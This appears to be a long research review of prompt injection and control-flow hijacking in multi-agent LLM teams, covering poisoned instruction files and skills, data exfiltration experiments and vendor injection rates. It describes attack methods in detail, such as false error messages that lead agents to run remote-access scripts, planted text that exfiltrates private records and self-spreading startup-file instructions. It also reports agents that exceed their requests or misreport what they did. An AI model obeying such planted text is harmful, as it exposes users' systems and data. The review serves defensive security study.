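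Selecting what a sub-agent inherits can improve accuracy when the selection is correct. When Hu and Ramachandran passed on the correct conclusion and left out the withdrawn copies, average accuracy on their synthetic tasks was 95%, compared with 74% under full inheritance. But they knew in advance which conclusion was correct, and they describe this result as an upper bound.

For stale context, Cai and colleagues propose a shared append-only log. When the parent discovers a planted segment, it records a revocation in the log. Before acting on anything it inherited, the child checks the log for revocations made after the child was created. This would neutralise the planted segment in a running child, but only if someone has already found it.

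It matters a great deal whether the model or a separate filter checks for revoked facts. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studied long-term memory stores that mark outdated facts as revoked but keep them. In two of the five systems tested, one of them only after a change of settings, a search returned both a revoked policy and its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Adding an instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which fact was out of date. A filter that withheld revoked records from the model reduced it to zero.

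Revocation is harder for a running sub-agent because the revoked text is already in its context. The harness would have to remove the text before the next call to the model, or block actions based on it. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework makes the check itself instead of relying on the model.

Even then, revoking the original segment in the log would not invalidate any notes, files or briefs that a sub-agent had already written under the segment's influence. The parent also controls the log, so a compromised parent could leave the planted text in force or revoke a genuine safety instruction.

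### What the soundness theorem promises

Cai and colleagues state a soundness theorem for the registry: for every agent b except the root, Access(b) ⊆ φ(b) = τ(ρ(b)), where φ(b) is the list of tools registered for b. The theorem also limits b's operations, such as spawning and stopping agents, to its registered capabilities. They give no proof, but the result follows because the registry blocks any tool or operation that is not registered for the agent.

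This holds only if every action passes through the registry. Li and colleagues found that the command-line agents they tested placed access checks in individual tools, so an agent could still write a file through the shell after the file tool had refused. A registry that lists tools by name would have the same weakness for any role that includes the shell, and a reviewer that runs a repository's tests may well need the shell. The reviewer would use only registered tools, as the theorem requires, but could still reach any file that the operating system or sandbox lets the shell access.

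Stopping an agent raises the same issue. Cai and colleagues attribute the sibling's termination to the agent's reasoning rather than a discrete tool call, so they propose holding any such request until the shared parent approves it. But a model only produces text, so some command must have reached the harness for the sibling to stop. The registry helps only if it controls how such commands reach the harness. Even an authorised stop may not work, since Li and colleagues found that a task's process could keep running after the task was reported as stopped.

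The theorem also takes the child's role as given. If planted text leads an orchestrator to create a hostile reviewer and give it a role with network access, the registry will enforce that role, including the network access. A parent can't grant more than it holds, but an orchestrator in charge of a whole project usually has broad permissions. The registry can limit what a hostile agent does, but it does not stop the orchestrator from creating one.

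That ceiling also rules out an arrangement some developers want. OpenClaw lets an operator set up an intake agent that cannot run commands but can hand work to a coding agent that can. A strict registry would forbid this if the intake agent spawned the coding agent. Allowing an exception would bring back the confused deputy problem, because a hostile message could lead the intake agent to ask the coding agent to run commands.

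Finally, an agent can do harm with tools it is allowed to use. For a related permission scheme, *DelegateGuard* (2026) includes a proof that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of the data sent cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. Even with read-only access and no network connection, the corrupted security reviewer can still leave a flaw out of its report.

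## Experiments on hijacking a fixed team of agents

Control-flow hijacking works through the messages that agents exchange while they work, and Cai and colleagues' model does not include those messages. Triedman and colleagues ran the original experiment in 2025 on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, which OpenAI and Google have long since replaced.

### The founding experiment

The attack relies on a sub-agent doing its job properly. A user asks the team what a file or web page contains. The attacker has written the content to look like a status report, such as an error message that includes a fix. The sub-agent that opens it relays the error accurately, and the orchestrator treats it as the sub-agent's own report rather than as content from an outside source. The orchestrator then assigns the supposed fix to an agent that can carry it out, and that agent runs the attacker's code.

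Triedman and colleagues tested this on three open-source frameworks, changing the default settings as little as possible. In AutoGen, they built a team with a file reader, a web reader, a programmer and an agent that runs code, and managed it in three ways: Magentic-One, an orchestrator that keeps a written ledger of the task; Selector, which picks the next agent without a ledger; and Round-Robin, which calls the agents in a set order. They also tested CrewAI's default orchestrator and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter. They tried two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, but the Gemini models didn't work in CrewAI.

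Each combination of orchestrator, model and type of content was tested with two wordings of the user's request and three templates for the false error, with ten runs per pairing. Each percentage is therefore based on 60 trials and has a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points either way.

The attacker's code was a short, undisguised script that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers altered the code-running agent so that it stopped and logged a success when it was about to run the script. An attack therefore counted as successful only if the team as a whole went along with it, not if an agent merely repeated the attacker's text.

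### Results with malicious web pages

In the main test, the user asked about a web page, and the page led the team to download a second file containing the script. The table gives the success rates that Triedman and colleagues report for each model and two versions of the average.

| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average, recomputed | Average, as printed |
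| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 58% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% | 45% |

The paper evidently swaps the AutoGen averages for its web test with those for a test in which the malicious file was already on the user's computer. Each printed set matches the other test's results. MetaGPT's average is also slightly off, which the swap doesn't explain. The paper's headline claim, that a malicious web page succeeds 45–64% of the time on average, should read roughly 49–77%.

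With the averages corrected, Round-Robin becomes the most vulnerable AutoGen arrangement in the web test, even though no model decides which agent goes next. If the agent that runs code gets a turn anyway, an attacker evidently only has to change what that agent receives, not the order of the agents. A developer who fixes the order in advance would therefore still be exposed to hijacking.

Ordinary indirect prompt injection hardly ever worked. Triedman and colleagues tried three templates from earlier research, which succeeded 0–1% of the time against the four orchestrators with reported results. They conclude that hijacking opens a new attack surface that the older attacks don't reach. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they adapted the hijacking text to each framework but used the baseline templates unchanged. Injections adapted to each framework might have succeeded more often.

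The comparison with direct requests is more persuasive. When a user directly asked for the same kind of remote connection, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never complied. The same model ran the script in 58–90% of trials when the request came through a web page and another agent's report. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gave little protection once the request looked like a routine step in somebody else's task.

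A low success rate didn't necessarily mean that a model was cautious. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the hardest model to hijack in nearly every test, yet it never refused the direct request and complied with it 41% of the time. It may have failed to follow the longer sequence of steps in a hijack. Triedman and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a separate test on CrewAI, in which the attacker tried to steal personal data. Attacks from a web page succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o in every role, but only 3% with GPT-4o-mini. If that explanation is right, more capable models could make some hijacks more reliable, at least until developers train them to recognise the attack.

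### Teams that went ahead after an agent refused

In several runs, one agent recognised the danger but the team carried on. Triedman and colleagues describe a CrewAI orchestrator that reasoned that running the attacker's file might be unsafe, so it decided to read the file safely instead. It practised by creating and reading a dummy file. It then noticed that the user had asked about a different file, returned to the attacker's file and ran it.

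In other CrewAI runs, the programming agent identified the script as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator had no other source of information, so it told the agent to proceed.

In one AutoGen run, the programming agent refused to write harmful code and advised the user to scan for malware. The file reader then gave an example of a dangerous command, labelled as something nobody should run, and the code-running agent ran it. The file contained an ordinary injection template with no false status report, a type of attack that almost always failed. The command ran despite the earlier refusal because the code-running agent's only job was to run code, and it had no part in the discussion of whether doing so was safe.

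In one case, a user accidentally triggered an attack by asking an AutoGen team about a harmless file that shared a folder with several malicious ones. The team answered correctly, then explored the folder without being asked, opened one of the malicious files and ran the script. A developer who asks a coding orchestrator about one document in an unfamiliar repository therefore can't assume that it will read only that document.

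The cases show that when one agent refuses, the rest of the team can still go ahead. Triedman and colleagues don't say how often any of this happened, so its contribution to the overall success rate is unknown.

### Where the 58–90% figure comes from

People often repeat this experiment's range of 58–90% as the success rate of a different attack, the sub-agent spawning trap. Franklin and colleagues cited the range in their passage on spawning traps. The Decoder then reported that these traps succeed between 58 and 90% of the time, according to "one cited study".

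The range in the GPT-4o column of the table above runs from 58% with Magentic-One to 90% with MetaGPT, for the web page that leads to a second file. None of the tests involved a new sub-agent or a repository, so the range can't be used to estimate how often a spawning trap works.

The rate also depends on how the malicious web content is presented. When Triedman and colleagues put everything on a single page, GPT-4o's rate in AutoGen fell to 27–37%, and when the page was only an image of the text, it was 25–37%. The top of the range varied even more with the setup. MetaGPT with GPT-4o scored 90% on the web test but 8% when the malicious file was already on the computer. Across all four models, results on the web test alone ran from 2% to 100%, so anyone quoting a single range from this paper has to specify the model, framework and kind of content.

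### A reconstruction in Google's framework

The security company Trail of Bits rebuilt the attack in July 2025 with Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework the original experiment had not covered. Its report, *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, presents working demonstrations. In the basic one, a user asks for a summary of a web page. The web-reading agent opens the page, and the page's content leads it to pass code to a second agent, which runs it.

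Some of the other demonstrated attacks last beyond a single task. In one, a web page causes the web-reading agent to save a false user preference. The harm comes later, when the user asks about a different page and the saved preference leads the agent to hand over code without asking for confirmation. The attacker has then corrupted an existing sub-agent as well as misdirected the team. Another attack exploits a loop in which the code-running agent creates web pages that the web-reading agent later visits, and each visit can trigger more code.

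Trail of Bits also built a team with a security check on incoming web content. The check missed planted text that reached the agents by another route, because its designers had assumed hostile text would come only from web pages. The company therefore argues that a check belongs in the software that coordinates the agents, where it covers every message, and that a check attached to one agent is easy to bypass.

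The Trail of Bits post doesn't name a model or give success rates, so it can't confirm the original percentages, but it does show that the weakness wasn't limited to three frameworks. Trail of Bits also classifies hijacking as a variant of prompt injection, whereas Triedman and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply. Both agree that making each agent resistant on its own does not secure the messages between them, which matters more to a defender than the label.

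### Stealing data past access controls

A team can do damage without running any code. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one planted text could make a team steal data that the attacker had no right to see. An orchestrator managed one sub-agent that answered questions from an employee database and another that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private table of social security numbers, which the database agent could open only when the user had permission.

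The database agent couldn't retrieve the private numbers for an attacker who used the system directly, so the attacker planted text in the public table and waited for someone with permission to ask an ordinary question, such as which department an employee worked in. If the attack succeeded, the database agent read the text and fetched the numbers, and the orchestrator told the email agent to send them out. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the privileged user supplying the authority. It also combines two of the outcomes worth distinguishing, because the database agent is corrupted when it follows the planted instructions, and its report then misdirects the rest of the team.

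Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version that used the database's layout and one that did not. They ran each version with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, ten times per combination, for 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only when the correct numbers reached the correct address, and reported the average number of user questions needed for one successful theft.

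| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 questions | 7–9 questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

The attack succeeded about once every 4–6 questions with GPT-4.1-mini (roughly 17–25%) and once every 17–23 with GPT-4.1 (roughly 4–6%). These rates are far below those for running malicious code, but users may query a database all day. Naik and colleagues calculate that even one success in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days, if everyone asks one question a day and the questions keep involving the planted record. Users might have noticed that something was wrong, because GPT-4.1's accuracy on the ordinary questions fell from 92%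 to about 62% with the largest database.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack that tried to send the data out by email, but some attacks succeeded in a variant without an email agent. There, the planted text asked for the private numbers to be put in the public table, where the attacker could read them later. When the attacker knew the layout, this worked about once in every 9–15 questions. Naik and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught Sonnet 4 to recognise suspicious email addresses, but they didn't test this.

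The choice of model for each role mattered too. When Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the sub-agents, the team leaked data about once in every 6–16 questions. The weaker database agent paraphrased the planted instructions, so the stronger orchestrator never saw anything suspicious. With the roles reversed, the team leaked data at most once in 84 questions and in most conditions never. In Triedman and colleagues' CrewAI tests, the orchestrator seemed to matter more. When the malicious file was already on the computer, GPT-4o directing GPT-4o-mini ran the script in 70% of trials, compared with 30% when the roles were reversed. The difference may arise because running the script took a series of correct assignments by the orchestrator, while the data theft needed the database agent to fetch the numbers.

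### Whether a team is more vulnerable than a single agent

These experiments don't show that a team is more vulnerable than one agent with the same tools, and Triedman and colleagues didn't make that comparison. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a study of how malicious emails get into an assistant's search results, does include one, and the gap looks large. With GPT-4o, a single AutoGen agent ran the attacker's code in 2–4% of cases, depending on how the email reached it, while a Magentic-One team did so in 56–80%. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 4–26% for the single agent and 36–56% for the team.

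According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, the likely explanation is that the code-running agent gets its instructions from a teammate and never sees the malicious email or the user's request. But the researchers also rewrote the attack for the team, following a template from earlier work on multi-agent systems, so some of the gap may come from the better-suited text.

Naik and colleagues ran a cleaner test, trying the table-copying attack on the database agent alone and then with an orchestrator above it. When the attacker didn't know the layout, adding the orchestrator made GPT-4.1 about four times as vulnerable, with the attack succeeding once in 42–63 questions instead of once in 167–250. The orchestrator made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less vulnerable, with the attack succeeding once in 24–62 questions instead of once in 23–39.

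Results also vary by model in the most recent direct comparison. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a CrewAI team of seven agents with a single CrewAI agent that had all the same tools. The agents shopped, read forums and handled passwords on a simulated web, and the attacker controlled only web pages. In one attack, a fake login page asked for the user's saved password. In the other, which was closer to the founding experiment, a shop's checkout failed and a planted forum post offered a fake fix that sent the user's session data to the attacker. The table pools runs with standard role prompts, with added security instructions and with an extra reasoning step, for 36 runs per cell.

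| Model | Fake login: single agent | Fake login: team | False remedy: single agent | False remedy: team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Where a single agent already failed nearly every time, a team could hardly do worse. Teams did much worse where the single agent resisted well, as GPT-5.4 did on the login page and Sonnet 4.6 did on the false remedy. In both cases, splitting the work removed most of the protection. Malla and Siby attribute this to lost context. When the file-handling agent received the request to upload a file, nothing in the request showed that the file held session data.

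GPT-5.2 is only an apparent counterexample. Its team fell for the false remedy less often than the single agent did, but this seems to be because the team was worse at its job. Malla and Siby read through the failed attacks on the GPT teams and found that 22 of 26 had failed because a sub-agent wrongly believed it lacked a tool. A better version of the team could lose this accidental protection.

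Sonnet 4.6 also repeated the pattern of recognising an attack without stopping it. Across both set-ups, it warned the user about the false remedy in 94% of runs, but the data reached the attacker in 32%, so some runs must have included both a warning and a theft.

A third attack was possible only against teams. Malla and Siby used two web pages to make two agents delegate to each other until CrewAI crashed. With standard prompts, the attack succeeded in 58–100% of runs with three of the models, while Sonnet 4.6 stopped before reaching the second page. No data was lost, and the crash came from the way CrewAI handles unfinished delegations, so in a different framework the attack might only waste time and money.

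### Evidence on current models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the original experiment on models from late 2026. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are much newer than GPT-4o, but Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced them too. Twelve trials per condition can detect only large effects.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as single agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. Conventional injections succeeded on the first try in about 2% of cases or fewer. This doesn't show how the same models would behave in a team, because conventional injections also succeeded only 0–1% of the time in Triedman and colleagues' experiment, while hijacking succeeded against the same teams most of the time.

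The new models were also less resistant to attacks that stayed close to the user's task. When the planted text was meant to produce a plausible but incorrect result, *On Task, Off Track* recorded first-try success rates between 3% for Opus 5 and 16% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A false status report is an attack of this kind, because the agent that acts on it is trying to finish what the user asked for. A strong orchestrator also may not be the agent that reads the hostile text. The problem that Wang and Mannby found with weaker sub-agents' reports occurred even with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as orchestrators.

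## Experiments with poisoned repositories, instruction files and skills

In the attacks on fixed teams, attackers had to disguise hostile text, usually as an error message or another agent's report. A repository offers a more direct route because it can contain files that coding agents are designed to treat as instructions. When the developer in the example downloads the unfamiliar repository, they also download its author's instructions to agents.

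### What a repository contains besides code

A repository can contain instruction files (AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md), sub-agent definitions, skills and configuration files. Skills often include scripts, and configuration files can add hooks, connect tool servers and set permissions.

Instruction files load automatically, while the orchestrator decides whether to use a sub-agent definition. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that skills load in two steps. The harness first puts each skill's name, location and short description in the system prompt, and the model opens the full instructions only if it decides the skill fits the task. An attacker's description can therefore reach the system prompt even if the agent never uses the skill.

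Approval steps, such as Claude Code's request to trust a folder, mostly cover files that run code or open connections. Skills get less protection. According to *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's contents as executable instructions without a dedicated permission prompt. Google confirmed a flaw in Gemini CLI, which trusted the folder automatically when it ran without an interactive terminal, as in an automated build. A developer who trusts a folder also trusts everything in it, and may have to decide before the review meant to inform that decision.

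Whether a file loads automatically seems to matter a great deal. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents without a reminder opened a repository's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting AGENTS.md, which always loads. In another study it cites, which involved no attacker, Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex an outdated instruction file, and the agents followed it in about 90% of their choices. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

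### Poisoned instruction files

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a file is hostile. They used an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write attacks and build the simulated files, websites and applications each attack needed. They then assembled a fixed benchmark of 330 cases from the results.

The benchmark covers five kinds of files that an agent keeps between tasks: AGENTS.md, a long-term memory file, a user profile, a description of the agent's persona and limits, and installed skills. For each kind, 30 cases test whether outside content can make the agent save hostile instructions there, and another 30 start with the instructions already in place and test whether the agent acts on them during a new task. The remaining 30 cases are ordinary indirect injections that involve no saved files.

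Li, Hu and colleagues tested seven harnesses: OpenClaw, the similar Nanobot, three security-focused alternatives (NemoClaw, SeClaw and ZeroClaw), and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The four models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro again, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two coding agents, they tested only instruction files, skills and ordinary injections. They scored the attack and the user's task separately, so one run could count as a success for both.

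| Test (30 cases each) | Codex, GPT-5.4: attack succeeded | Codex: user's task completed | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5: attack succeeded | Claude Code: user's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary indirect injection | 23.3% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Saving hostile text in the instruction file | 76.7% | 86.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Installing a hostile skill | 53.3% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
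| Acting on an already poisoned instruction file | 63.3% | 76.7% | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Acting on an already installed hostile skill | 66.7% | 86.7% | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Ordinary injections succeeded in seven of 30 attempts against Codex and five of 30 against Claude Code. These samples are too small to rank the two products, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 12 to 41% for Codex and 7 to 34% for Claude Code.

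The test with an already poisoned instruction file most closely resembles the repository review, because the repository's author writes AGENTS.md and doesn't need to trick an agent into changing it. Codex carried out the attack in 63.3% of these cases, nearly three times its rate for ordinary injections. Claude Code showed no such increase. The comparison is rough because the poisoned-file and ordinary injection tests use different attacks.

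The harness may matter as much as the model. With Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw acted on the poisoned instruction file in 26 of 30 cases, while Claude Code did so in four. However, Claude Code completed the user's task in only 36.7% of these cases, compared with 83.3% for OpenClaw, so it may have avoided some attacks by getting less done. The selection of cases was also skewed against OpenClaw, because Li, Hu and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

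That selection raises all the rates. After 1,500 cases had been generated, only 20.1% of the attacks that tried to save hostile text had qualified, and 46.1% of those that started with the text already in place. The benchmark therefore measures the success of an attacker who tests attacks in advance and discards the failures. A real attacker can do the same, at least with a harness that is free to download. On AgentDojo, the older set of simulated tasks, no more than 1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5, so a low attack success rate there is weak evidence that an agent can handle a hostile repository.

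*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes AgentWorm, an experiment in which one hostile message made OpenClaw write instructions into its own startup file, run them after a restart and pass them to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and in 82% when it arrived through a malicious skill. Once in the startup file, the instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. They could spread further through a shared repository, because anyone who downloads a committed AGENTS.md gets whatever an agent wrote in it.

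### Poisoned skills

Skills are harder to screen than web pages because they consist mostly of instructions. Even a model that kept instructions and data perfectly separate would have to judge which of a skill's instructions to follow.

Schmotz and colleagues built their benchmark around that judgement. They added hostile instructions to 23 skills, for jobs such as editing presentations, and ran them in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting a user's files. Others were harmful only in some contexts, such as backing up documents to an outside server, which is a data leak unless the company has approved the server.

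The table gives results for the plainly harmful instructions. The last column shows the share of these instructions that worked at least once when the researchers varied the skill, the position in the file and the user's task.

| Model | Success in a single run | Success in at least one of several runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
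| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |

The two columns cover different subsets of attacks and use different AI judges, so the gaps between them are approximate. Models differ widely, and neither size nor specialization predicts their resistance. Haiku 4.5, a small model, did best in single runs. GPT-5.2-Codex, which is trained for coding, was more than twice as vulnerable as the general GPT-5.2.

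Without any policy to judge them by, agents followed the context-dependent instructions in 41–79% of cases, depending on the model. Not all of these are clear failures, since a careful employee might also follow a plausible backup rule. Schmotz and colleagues therefore added a warning that the action broke company policy. Across three models, this reduced the average rate from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker also controlled the skill's short description, warned agents still failed in 43.7% of cases, nearly as often as unwarned agents had without that advantage. (The paper's text gives smaller average effects for the description than its table, which is the source of these figures.)

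They also tested a policy that explicitly authorised the action, which made it correct to carry out. Most models then carried out the action more often, but the Claude models seemed to be an exception. Some of Claude's lower attack rates may therefore reflect general caution about skills rather than an ability to tell a hostile instruction from an approved one.

Attacks worked more often when the harmful step was in a separate script. Context-dependent attacks succeeded in 71.8% of cases with a script and 53.8% without one. For plainly harmful attacks, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. Schmotz and colleagues found that models often ran the script without checking it. *AgentSpy* (2026), which tests a tool for monitoring what agents do on a computer, used similar script attacks and recorded 18 successes in 25 runs. The agent's own log showed only the command that started the script, not the files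 the script read or deleted, so an orchestrator or developer relying on that log would miss the harm.

Qu and colleagues studied an attack that needs no hostile instruction. They put malicious code into the sample code and configuration templates in skills' documentation, then tested whether agents copied it into their own work. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand 81 handwritten skills into 1,070, and ran every one on eight pairings of harness and model. They assumed the agent had already loaded the poisoned skill.

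Their main result, a "bypass rate" of 11.6–33.5%, includes runs in which the agent wrote the malicious code but never ran it. Agents ran the code in 2.3–27.1% of trials. Both figures are useful because code that an agent only writes can still do damage if the developer runs it later.

The lowest bypass rate is also misleading. It comes from Codex with GPT-5.4, where 61% of trials ended in technical errors that Qu and colleagues counted in the total. Excluding those trials, Codex wrote or ran malicious code in about 30% of trials rather than 11.6%, and ran it in about 10% rather than 3.8%.

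Qu and colleagues ran three of the models both in Claude Code and in OpenHands, an open-source harness that relied on the model's own safety training. The open-weight model GLM-4.7 ran the malicious code in 2.4% of trials in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6's overall rate also rose, from 2.3% to 10.7%, so Qu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that strong safety training makes the harness's protections nearly redundant. Their reason is that only five attacks that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands.

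For comparison, Qu and colleagues put explicit instructions in the skills, which never worked in 1,070 trials on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. They acknowledge that they tested only one, fairly simple kind of instruction. Schmotz and colleagues found a success rate of 46.3% with the older Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that better-disguised instructions are a fairer test, although the newer model may also be more resistant.

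All of these experiments start with a poisoned skill, so they don't measure how likely a user is to encounter one. An audit cited in *EVOMAL* (2026) found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 on marketplaces, or about one in 630. A user's risk also depends on how often people install the malicious ones.

### Rates reported by Anthropic and OpenAI

System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, contain much lower rates for some kinds of injection. The table combines figures from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, with OpenAI's results from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. An adaptive attacker adjusts its attack after seeing how the model responds. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models.

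| Model (2026) | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, without added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, without added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
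| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Share of all attempts | 3.77% |

Newer models did better than their predecessors on the same tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 2.09% on the coding test and 5.5% on Gray Swan's. Comparisons across different tests are less reliable. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a coding test in February, but this does not show that it was safer than Opus 4.8, because the later test may have used a stronger attacker.

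The number of attempts can matter more than the model. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the attacker's chance of success rose from 17.8% on the first try to 78.6% after 200. The meaning of a 0.41% rate therefore depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If it is the success rate per attempt, and attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. In practice, successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeds would be much smaller.

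In OpenAI's tests, direct attacks, in which someone types the hostile text as the user, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses, generated these attacks. The success rate for indirect attacks, which can arrive through a code repository, was about 75 times higher. TechRepublic notes that these rates measure success in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach in actual use.

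Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since August, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so current rates may be lower. But a very low rate for attacks through web pages and tool results would not show that instruction files are safe. At most 1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, yet Codex running the same model followed a poisoned AGENTS.md in most of the *AutoRedClaw* cases.

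### No direct measurement of hostile sub-agent creation

No published experiment appears to have measured how often an orchestrator creates a sub-agent from a role prompt supplied by a repository, so the sub-agent spawning trap that Franklin and colleagues describe has no measured success rate of its own.

Several experiments come close to a spawning attack. Cai and colleagues showed a new sub-agent inheriting a hostile instruction, but they had put that instruction in the parent's memory themselves. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies orchestrators that assign work to existing sub-agents, one of which pursues an attacker's goal. In one case, the orchestrator let the safer sub-agent describe the configuration and gave the hostile one the role, scope and permissions it needed to write poisoned guidance into permanent files. A spawning attack also requires the orchestrator to grant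 such access, but here the hostile sub-agent was already part of the system.

*EVOMAL* tested coding agents that save code they have written as skills for later use. Six models copied planted malicious code into their new skills on 20.3–41.8% of the relevant tasks, up to 32 percentage points more often than in a control without the planted code. The skill libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. Deleting the original file would leave those copies in place, under names the agent chose. These rates don't carry over to sub-agents, because a skill has no context or permissions of its own.

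Multiplying the published rates together would not give a valid estimate of the missing one either. For a hostile definition file to work, the harness has to accept it, the orchestrator has to choose the agent it defines, and the new sub-agent has to have useful access and follow its role prompt. The experiments on similar steps used different models, harnesses and attacks, and success at one step may change the odds at the next. For example, an orchestrator that does not detect a problem in the role prompt is probably also more likely to grant the sub-agent the tools it requests.

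A direct test would give an orchestrator an ordinary task in a repository that contains a hostile sub-agent definition. It would record separately whether the orchestrator created the sub-agent, what access the sub-agent received and whether it did any harm. The test would also need to have a single agent read the same text, to show whether creating a sub-agent added any risk. Yang and colleagues found that most evaluations lack this comparison.

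## Experiments with a weaker sub-agent reading forged files

A forged record states something false and leaves the agent to draw the wrong conclusion. Unlike most of the hostile repositories and skills described so far, it contains no instructions or malicious code, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect it. Wang and Mannby tested whether a strong orchestrator accepts such a record more often when a cheaper model reads the files for it. In their clearest comparison, Claude Opus 5 accepted the false version in 1 of 180 runs when it searched the files itself, and in 75 of 180 when Claude Haiku 4.5 searched them on its behalf.

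Researchers already knew that plain false content can pass through a team of agents. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added as few as 13 words to the search result for a single public page. When the search returned that page, 38–51% of the agents' reports mentioned whatever the added words promoted. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) compared five team designs but, unlike Wang and Mannby's experiment, did not vary how capable the agent reading the evidence was.

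### The file store

Each of the 180 items pairs a fictional fact, such as who designed a certain treaty, with a question that offers two names. The fact is invented, so no model can have learned the answer in training. Both names appear in the files, so a model has to read the files properly to choose the right one. The researchers put the genuine record in a folder with other genuine files, then added one or more forged files supporting the wrong name, without removing the genuine record.

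The forgeries had two deliberate flaws. They were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. They came in several types:

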